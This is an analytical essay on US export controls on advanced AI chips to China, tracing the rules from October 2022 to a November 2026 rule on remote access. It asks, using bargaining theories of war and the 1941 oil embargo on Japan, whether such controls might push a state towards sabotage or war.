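# Restricting AI chips and the risk of provoking rival states

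## What the controls restrict and where they stand

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls ban the export of listed goods and technology or require a government licence for it. American officials defend the policy as a way to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons programmes and, increasingly, to stay ahead in AI. Some analysts worry that a state shut out of a technology it considers decisive may do things it would otherwise reject, such as skipping safety precautions, sabotaging a rival's AI projects or attacking Taiwan, where factories make most of the chips. How seriously to take that worry depends first on what the controls stop, which Washington has changed several times.

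### Why AI needs so many chips

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. To train a language model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using an enormous body of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a short word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024, would therefore take 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations.

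Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current licensing dispute, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H200 would need some 2,900 years for the training run, and 20,000 of them, wired together to exchange results constantly, would need a little under two months. The leading developers have since trained models well beyond this scale. Finished models also need chips, since every answer uses compute, and an agent that works on a task for hours uses a lot.

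Chips are also the easiest ingredient of AI to withhold, because they are physical objects made in very few factories, while methods spread through papers and people, and anyone can copy data. Compute governance builds on this by using control over chips and data centres to influence who can build which AI systems.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

The AI supply chain has several chokepoints, which are stages of production that only a few firms or countries can perform and can therefore deny to everyone else.

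Nvidia, in California, designs most of the AI chips that data centres outside China buy. AMD is its main American competitor, and Google designs its own chips. Nearly all designers rely on software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from the German-owned Siemens EDA. American companies dominate chip design, but Chinese companies, above all Huawei, can also design capable AI chips. The Chinese companies' difficulty is in getting their chips manufactured.

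The tightest chokepoint is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths produce finer features. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm in the world that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light (13.5 nanometres), and none has gone to China. Chinese factories use older 193-nanometre machines and expose the same layer several times to get comparable detail, which takes longer and ruins more chips. American and Japanese companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron) dominate the market for much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers.

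TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates nearly all of the leading AI processors, most of them in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies near its level, and China's best chip manufacturer, SMIC, is some years behind.

Each processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, because it does no work while it waits for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all of this memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the specialised work of joining memory and processor on a shared base of silicon. Data centres then combine thousands of finished chips with networking, cooling and a large supply of electricity. Anyone with money, land and power can build one in any country that allows it. The controls are easiest to evade at this last stage, and much of the policy since 2023 has tried to extend the controls to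 it.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict chips made in Taiwan or Korea. It extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Almost every advanced factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

### From October 2022 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and any item bound for a Chinese supercomputer (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia promptly offered China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly.

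In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold for a licence was 4,800. An H200 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the list. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* includes "impairing" China's development of its own chip industry among the aims of the December rules.

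The most ambitious version of the controls came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. It also added a control on model weights, the file of trained parameters that lets its holder run the model. Industry protested, as did American allies placed in less favorable tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for a year and a half.

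Policy towards China itself then loosened. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with a 25% fee for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law in January, requiring officials to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out the limits, which are a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the first limit, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is far above it. A Chinese firm could now hope to buy a chip with more than three times the performance that triggered the 2023 licence requirement. Supporters argued that such sales keep Chinese developers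 dependent on American hardware.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile begun using the best chips remotely, by renting computing power from foreign data centres instead of owning or importing the chips. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not make clear whether renting out computing power counted. This remote access grew quickly. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of American AI chips, well above where the size of their economies would place them.

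The response was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under a presidential order, the official text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier texts used "Artificial Intelligence". The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, but most accounts say the rule was released on the 16th. It took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. The rule gives 90 days only to data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to the companies in question. They must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

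The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case rather than refusing them all. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, the operator needs a licence then.

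"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750. The training run described above would take nearly four years on 760 H200s. The threshold therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough computing power for small models and a good deal of everyday use, but not for frontier training unless it has a licence. Splitting one big run across several sites does not help much, because sites that share workloads over a network count as one.

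The rule also requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file the required reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a downgrade of their status. The rule makes it harder for chip factories to accept advanced designs from companies in restricted places, which closes off the option of designing chips at home and having them made in Taiwan. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

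The Bureau maintains that renting chips to Chinese firms on this scale had been a violation since 2023. Lawyers have questioned this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the Bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and Morrison Foerster call the retroactive claims "contestable". Whatever a court would decide, a Chinese company that rented chips believing this was legal has some reason to doubt that the routes permitted today will stay open.

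Days before the rule came out, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed International, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of the controls.

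### Chips approved and chips delivered

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed the Commerce Department's chip licenses for China on the day the rule took effect, while Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips, and the department approved 879,000, about a quarter. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four buyers account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

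The approved numbers are very large compared with the new rental threshold, enough to fill more than a thousand data centres with 760 chips each. If the chips had arrived, it would be hard to call the 2026 policy a blockade.

Most of the chips approved for China have not arrived. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell one H200 there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May around ten Chinese firms had clearance, but none had received a delivery. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The records that came out in November are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips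 for China* (2026), and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. No official count of deliveries is public. The delay was partly due to Beijing's doubts about letting companies buy the chips.

Deliveries and approvals both matter for judging how China might react. Deliveries determine how much computing power Chinese developers have now, and the opening of December 2025 has barely changed that. Approvals are better evidence of American intentions. The US government licensed 879,000 advanced chips in six months, so it is not trying to cut China off completely, though it could stop granting licenses.

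### What the controls are for

American officials have given at least three reasons for the policy, often in the same document, and the differences between these reasons affect how threatening the policy looks to rival states.

The oldest aim of the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a statement that the 2022 and 2023 rules target chips "critical for military advantage". On this view, access should depend on who the buyer is, so a hospital in Chengdu should be able to get chips that an army laboratory cannot. This distinction is hard to enforce in practice because the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and inspectors cannot easily tell which from outside. Controls with a military purpose therefore tend to spread to the whole civilian sector.

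Another reason is to keep a lead in AI itself. Squire Patton Boggs lists delaying China's development of advanced AI as an aim of the December 2024 rules. According to the November 2026 text, the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. This is containment in the strict sense, a policy meant to keep a rival's capability below one's own.

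The purpose closest to AI safety is to limit the spread of dangerous systems, whoever might hold them. The Diffusion Rule came closest to serving this purpose because it extended licensing to friendly countries and controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but the government never enforced the rule. The November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but only as threats from hostile states that might use American computing power, and it does not replace the control on weights.

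What China could offer in response to the controls depends on which of these purposes they serve. It could in principle satisfy a military objection by accepting inspections or by keeping chips with civilian buyers. It might even share the interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, so a bargain on that is at least conceivable. But if the aim is to keep China behind, it could satisfy that aim only by staying behind. It therefore matters which purpose Chinese leaders believe is the real one. The policy has swung from worldwide licensing to mass approvals and back towards restriction within two years, which gives them evidence for several readings.

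### The range of possible responses

The mildest response to the controls is to replace foreign chips and chipmaking tools with domestic ones, which China calls self-reliance. This is expensive and slow, but it is legal and not aimed at anybody, and it gradually reduces the leverage that made the controls possible. A government in a hurry might also let its developers skip safety work to make up for missing hardware, which could endanger everyone even though it involves no attack.

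Evasion goes further, and includes smuggling, front companies and the kind of rented compute that the November rule now restricts. Economic retaliation is more openly hostile because it is meant to harm the other side. China, for example, has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

A state that could not catch up might use sabotage to slow the leader down, for example by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or by damaging a data centre or its power supply. War would be the most extreme response, most plausibly over Taiwan, where an attack would endanger the factories that supply the leader's chips.

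A desperate response is a dangerous and self-damaging act that a state would reject if it expected its position to hold. A response can be severe without being desperate. China was subsidising chip factories long before October 2022 and would presumably have continued without any controls, and its claim to Taiwan long predates AI chips. The controls would make sabotage or war more likely only if they changed what Chinese leaders expect to happen if they wait.

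## Why a state that expects to fall behind might gamble

A government that expects to lose ground has a reason to act while it is still strong. That alone does not explain war, or even sabotage, because a fight would hurt the rising state too, and the two governments could look for a deal to avoid it. Much of the modern theory of war is about why governments sometimes cannot find such a deal. This theory gives the clearest explanation of how a chip ban could lead to a desperate response, but the explanation depends on many conditions.

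### Promises that nobody can enforce

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) compares states in a dispute to two people dividing $100. Either can force a fight over the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if p is state A's probability of winning a war, and a and b are the losses A and B would suffer from fighting, as shares of the stake, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between p − a and p + b. War always does some damage, so this range is never empty.

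Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states fight. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about it, so the two may misjudge which bargains both would prefer to war. The second is a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know which bargains those are. The side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep a bargain, and no court or police force can make it do so. The declining side may then choose preventive war, which means fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

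In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an attack. His example is Germany's leaders in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have invaded anyone, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable, and nobody would have believed a Russian promise to hold back. Chinese leaders could likewise fear American AI without expecting an American invasion, if they believed that a United States with far better AI could dictate terms in every dispute and that one president's assurances would not bind the next.

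Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory, all of which involve a large, rapid shift in power. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival concessions to avoid war, but it can deliver only some of them now. The rival knows that the state could refuse to deliver the rest once it is stronger. On this account, chip controls become dangerous if they cause, or seem about to cause, a sudden, large fall in China's relative power.

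### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. A year's delay reduces the value of a payoff by a tenth, so the discount factor d is 0.9, and holding the stake forever is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year and q from next year on. A war reduces its payoff by a one-time amount c. The winner keeps the stake forever, and the loser gets nothing.

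War now is worth p/(1 − d) − c. If the state waits, it can get at most the whole stake this year. From next year, its stronger rival will concede only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is q/(1 − d) − c, or nothing if that number is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d × max(0, q/(1 − d) − c).

If p is 0.5 and c is 1, war now is worth 4. If the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.45, waiting is worth up to 4.15 and a deal is possible. If it will fall to 0.40, waiting is worth at most 3.7 and the state attacks. The tipping point is about 0.43, so a drop of about seven percentage points is enough for war, even though both governments know the odds and would prefer an enforceable deal. The inequality is Fearon's, except that he writes it in terms of the rising state's chances.

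The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. Suppose the state's chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.30 at two points a year. The total decline is three times the sudden drop that leads to war, yet the state never gains by going to war, because each year the rival can compensate it for the next year's loss by giving it a share of what is at stake that year. In the first year, a share of about 58% would be enough. A chip gap that widens a little every year resembles this gradual decline, while the expectation that AI will cross some threshold within a year or two and transform military power resembles the sudden drop.

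The cost of war matters even more. Once c reaches 4, war now is worth no more than 1, while waiting is always worth at least 1 if the rival offers the whole of this year's stake. The state then never gains by going to war now, even if its later chance of winning falls to zero. Powell finds a similar limit in a model where war destroys part of the stake. If the states are very patient, preventive war requires a shift in the odds of about 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth of the stake, and 50 points when it destroys a third. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half, which is a strong reason to doubt that a shortage of chips alone would lead China to start one.

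### When falling behind means ruin

In the example so far, the worst that can happen in peacetime is that the state gives up the stake and carries on. But a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that others can no longer resist its demands, could also demand disarmament or a change of government. Suppose submitting on those terms is worth −5 instead of 0, while a state that loses a war still loses only the stake and c.

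Suppose instead that war costs 6, well above the point where fighting stopped making sense, and that the later chance of winning is 0.2. War now is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and war next year would be worth 2 − 6 = −4. Even −4 is better than submitting, so the rival has to concede only enough to leave the state at −4. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6, less than war now, so the state fights. The last two rows of the table have the same odds and cost of war and differ only in the value of submission.

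| Cost of war (c) | Later chance of winning (q) | Value of submission | War now | Waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −5 | −1.0 | −2.6 |

The result depends on what the −5 covers. It assumes that losing a war is less bad than submitting without one, which could be true of a limited war that leaves the loser's government in place. If a lost war also brought the −5, war and waiting would tie at −3.5. At these odds, fear of ruin would still raise the losses from fighting at which war stops being worthwhile from 4 to 6, but it would no longer make a war with losses of 6 attractive. Acts that harm the attacker less are easier to justify on either assumption. Sabotage harms the attacker far less than war does, which is part of the logic of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction),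 the claim that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

A wider chip gap lowers q, but if war would be destructive, this doesn't change a state's decision whether to gamble as long as it can survive falling behind. A state that believes second place means subjugation will decide differently, even with the same number of chips. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes an early Cold War dispute in the United States over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. The dispute depended on how dangerous it would be to come second. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was safe enough to come second for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

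*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems. The conclusion follows if superintelligence would bring dominance and governments expect it to. If they instead expect a useful technology that rivals will acquire a year or two later, the argument gives them little reason to fight.

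### How controls can lower the risk

The same arithmetic also supports the controls. With c at 1, a declining state gains from war only if its present chance of winning is above 0.2, however bleak its future. A restriction that lowered China's chance below that level would therefore remove its incentive to fight.

Chip controls tend to reduce a state's chances of winning a later war before they reduce its chances of winning one now, which gives it a reason to fight early. A state would fight this year mostly with ships and missiles that already exist, and a ban on new AI chips does not affect them. The ban affects the weapons, intelligence analysis and economy of later years, so it makes war less attractive only after it has been in force for some time. It is also uncertain whether China is the declining state. Its economy and navy have gained on America's for decades, and a government that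 expects this to continue has good reason to wait unless it thinks AI will outweigh everything else.

The leader also has a preventive motive if it fears being caught. Suppose it would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.5 once its rival has caught up. With c at 1, war now is worth 7 to the leader and waiting is worth at most 4.6. To rule out preventive war, c would have to reach 7 instead of 4. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Eisenhower thought that America could deter a Soviet attack, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive it to war or dictatorship, and that it might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war because it requires no shift in power, only that deterring the threat forever costs more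 than fighting once to remove it.

The United States did not attack, so Eisenhower's letter is evidence only that leaders feel the motive. Export controls give such a leader a way to slow the rival down without going to war. If the controls work, Washington has less reason to worry about falling behind and Beijing has more. If Chinese factories produce enough chips to replace the ones withheld, Washington has reason to worry again.

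### Fear without hostile intent

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, states understand each other's motives perfectly, but Jervis starts from states that do not. In his security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

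The security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI chips are hard to classify as either, since the same processors can find software flaws for a defender to repair or an attacker to use. It is not yet clear whether AI will favour attack or defence. A state's vulnerability also matters. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to intervene early. Similarly, a country that can make its own advanced chips can wait to see what its rival does, while one that cannot is more likely to feel, as Austria did, that it must act early.

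Jervis also describes how a demand for superiority looks to the other side. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted Japan to accept 60% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and Japan wanted 70%. The American insistence on 60% made the Japanese delegate suspect that the United States wanted to keep open the possibility of attack. Trying to stay ahead of China in AI invites the same suspicion much more than denying chips to weapons laboratories does.

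Governments often fail to see this. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had anything to fear from the NATO treaty. Jervis objects that a government that reasons this way will take any countermeasure as proof of aggressive intent. American officials would repeat the mistake if they regarded the controls as purely defensive and read every Chinese reaction as aggression. But a government can also be too sympathetic to a rival. Jervis gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

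The security dilemma predicts that chip restrictions will lead to suspicion, stockpiling, faster military programmes and a drive for domestic production, even if both governments want only to keep what they have. It explains war less well. Fearon points out that mutual fear does not show why two states could not negotiate, so explaining why they would fight still requires a commitment problem or a misjudgment.

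### Expected trade

Jervis notes that a country that is not self-sufficient must worry about its supplies in wartime, and he counts this worry among the reasons for Japan's expansion before the Second World War. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in the journal *International Security*, describes the debate that grew out of such cases. Liberals argue that trade prevents war because it gives states more to lose from fighting. Realists answer that dependence makes a state vulnerable, and that the state may try to escape this by seizing the resources and markets it needs.

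The political scientist Dale Copeland argued, in a 1996 article and a 2015 book both called *Economic Interdependence and War*, that either side can be right. The outcome depends on "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment", as quoted by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholarly reviews. A heavily dependent state that expects trade to continue has much to lose from war. If it expects a cut-off, it expects to lose the trade anyway, and may want to act before its stocks run down. A state that trades little is less affected in either case. Hu (2021), a doctoral student at Peking University, explains in a review of the book that Copeland combines the economics of trade with the theory of preventive war and assumes that states mainly want security. On that reading, a state that expects its trade to suffer has one more reason to think it is about to decline.

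Copeland's theory predicts that chip controls are most dangerous when China still depends heavily on foreign chips but no longer expects to keep getting them. Current deliveries matter less than this expectation, so the American approvals of H200 sales should have reassured Chinese leaders if they expected the licensing to last, even though few chips arrived. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power would have the opposite effect. The theory also qualifies the argument that sales keep Chinese developers safely dependent on American hardware, because dependence restrains a buyer only while it expects to keep buying. The risk would be highest in the years before China became self-reliant and would eventually fall if it succeeded.

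One can object that Copeland is restating ordinary economics, since only future costs matter to a decision. A more serious problem is that expectations are hard to observe, and historians can too easily infer them from what a state later did. Trade figures are a poor guide to expectations. Beijing itself hesitated to let Chinese companies buy the H200, and a government that turns down chips may expect a cut-off or may simply want to protect its own manufacturers.

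### Losses and the appetite for risk

All the calculations above assume that a government weighs gains and losses evenly, but people often don't. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five took the certain sum, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. People judged each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and they took more risk to avoid losses.

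This can tip a close decision. In the case above where the chance of winning falls only to 0.45, waiting is worth 4.15 and war 4.0, so a calculating government waits. But a leader who regards permanent possession of the stake, worth 10, as normal sees waiting as a certain loss of 5.85, and war as an even chance of losing 1 (the cost of the war, if the state wins) or 11 (that cost plus the stake, if it loses). Kahneman and Tversky later estimated that the pain of a loss grows roughly with its size raised to the power 0.88, so a loss twice as large hurts a little less than twice as much. On that scale, the pain of waiting is 4.7 and the average pain of war is 4.6, so the leader chooses war.

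On this theory, China's response to chip controls depends on its leaders' reference point, the situation they regard as normal. If that is the open market before October 2022, they will see every restriction since then as a loss to recover. If they have adjusted to scarcity, they will see a new licence as a gain and should avoid risking it. Granting access and then withdrawing it would be more provocative than never granting it, so frequent changes in American policy could do harm that a steady ban would not.

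Prospect theory is the weakest of these theories for predicting what a state will do. Kahneman and Tversky asked individuals about hypothetical money at stated odds, while governments decide in committees without knowing the odds. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people become cautious instead when a large loss is unlikely, which is why they buy insurance. A leader who would accept an even gamble to avoid a setback might still refuse to run a small risk of nuclear war. Powell shows that even risk-seeking states have bargains available that both would prefer to fighting. Fear of loss means those bargains require larger concessions, but the states would still go to war only if something prevented them from keeping a bargain.

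### Divided governments, unknown odds and partial bargains

The worked example treats each state as a single mind. Powell instead divides one state into a faction in power and a faction out of it. If a settlement would be good for the country but would likely remove the ruling faction from office, while victory in a war would probably keep it there, the rulers may prefer war, which offers them a larger share of a smaller total. The opposition would gain by promising to look after the rulers if they accepted the settlement, but nobody can enforce that promise either. Chip controls that barely affect China's military prospects could therefore still raise the risk of war if its leaders came to believe that technological humiliation would drive them from power. Internal divisions can also make war less likely, since companies and officials who profit from trade have reason to resist a rupture.

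The example also assumes that both sides know the odds. If each of the players dividing $100 were certain of winning, each would value a fight at $80 and no split could satisfy both. Governments could easily disagree that much about AI, because they keep their best systems secret and no two great powers have fought a war with them. But more information would not always make war less likely. Powell observes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming surer of what Hitler wanted, because it had concluded that it could not live with his demands. Similarly, the situation might be more dangerous if China knew for certain that an American developer was months away from a decisive advantage than if it were unsure. Even with a good model, nobody could forecast a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining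 a single case to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

War breaks out in the example mainly because the rising state is assumed to have nothing lasting to offer, but real states sometimes do. Fearon mentions the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. When a shift in power results from a policy, states can also negotiate over the shift itself. Washington cannot promise that a future president will share the benefits of AI, but it can let China have some of the chips used to produce it, which will keep working for years once they are in Chinese data centres, whoever is president.

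Such a transfer also makes the recipient stronger, and the giver has to consider what the recipient will ask for next. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. Powell reports a later, more encouraging result of Fearon's, that two sides can keep adjusting without fighting if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, and that war requires a concession that shifts it sharply. Chips suit small steps because a seller can ship them in batches, and Jervis recommends breaking up large transactions so that each side can check the other's conduct while it still has little to lose. The danger would be a batch that carried the buyer across some threshold in AI. A licence for chips that haven't been delivered gives the buyer much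 less security than the chips themselves, since Washington can still withdraw it.

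## How states responded to earlier embargoes

The best-known embargo that ended in war is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Records survive of the conferences where Japan's leaders argued about their shrinking fuel stocks, so historians can follow their reasoning almost week by week. But this is only one case, and Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years without the restrictions leading to war.

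### Japan runs short of oil

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and imported much of what it needed for the war. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, 90% of Japan's oil came from abroad, at least three-quarters of that from the United States. The only other convenient supplier was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

The United States tightened its restrictions in steps. It banned sales of aviation fuel and some grades of steel and scrap iron in July 1940, all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper early in 1941. Officials justified nearly all of these bans as necessary for American rearmament. President Roosevelt let sales of ordinary oil continue because he thought cutting them off would drive Japan to seize the Indies.

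In late July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the Indies. Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets, so Japan needed permission to release dollars for every purchase. He expected that cutting off oil would lead to war, and he intended to keep selling some. He described the freeze as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk now and then. But officials in the State and Treasury departments, including Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, had wanted harsher sanctions for years, and they turned down every application. Their refusals cut off Japan's oil without an order from Roosevelt, who found out in August and did not reverse them. The chip rules of 2026 also have officials judge applications case by case, so officials could again make restrictions harsher than their leaders intended.

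Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. Its stored oil would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major campaign. Japanese estimates varied. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had fuel for a year and a half of war. He doubted it could win in that time, and advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with the Americans. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of economic planning, said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even under strict rationing.

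At a conference on 6 September, Japan's leaders gave diplomacy until early October. Prime Minister Prince Konoye wanted to concede temporarily over the troops in China. War Minister General Tojo refused, and on 18 October he replaced Konoye. In November Tojo warned that in two years Japan would have no petroleum for military use, and that it would become a "third-class nation" if it "just sat tight". His government made two last offers. In the second, it offered to leave southern Indochina at once in return for oil and a free hand in China. American military planners favoured a temporary agreement to gain time, but the two governments never reached one. The Japanese fleet sailed for Hawaii on 26 November, and the government made its final decision to go to war on 1 December.

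Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is a clear example of a desperate response to an embargo. Its planners meant to cripple the American fleet, seize the Indies, Malaya and the Philippines, fortify the islands around them and then negotiate. They did not expect to conquer the United States, and Record writes that in their more sober moments they had little hope of winning a long war.

### What the embargo changed

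Record concludes that Japan went to war because of pride and the threat of economic destruction. The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China. Japan's leaders feared that Washington would then demand that they leave Manchuria, and perhaps Korea and Formosa, and Washington had no way to bind itself not to. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and Tojo's warning is close to what Copeland's theory of trade expectations predicts.

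The argument against blaming the embargo is that Japan had planned its expansion, and accepted the risk of war, before the embargo began. In 1936 the Japanese government adopted an army programme that called for a "firm position" on the Asian mainland and expansion into southeast Asia for raw materials. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics. By January 1941 pilots were photographing the Malayan coast, ministries were printing currency for the territories to the south, and Admiral Yamamoto had his staff working on an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze on Japanese assets, an Imperial Conference approved the move into Indochina and resolved not to be deterred by the possibility of war with Britain and America. Record himself calls Japanese aggression in Asia the root cause, and thinks war was probably inevitable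 by the end of 1941.

The embargo probably affected when Japan went to war more than whether it tried to expand. Morton finds that in the 1930s the Japanese forces had no specific plan for attacking a coalition of Western powers. The army and navy agreed on one by the middle of August 1941, about three weeks after the freeze. If oil had still been arriving, Konoye would have had more time to negotiate. By December the German advance in Russia, which had encouraged Japan's hawks, had stalled outside Moscow, and a government with enough oil to wait until spring might have decided differently. This is a guess, but it illustrates how an embargo can raise the risk of war more by setting a deadline than by causing resentment.

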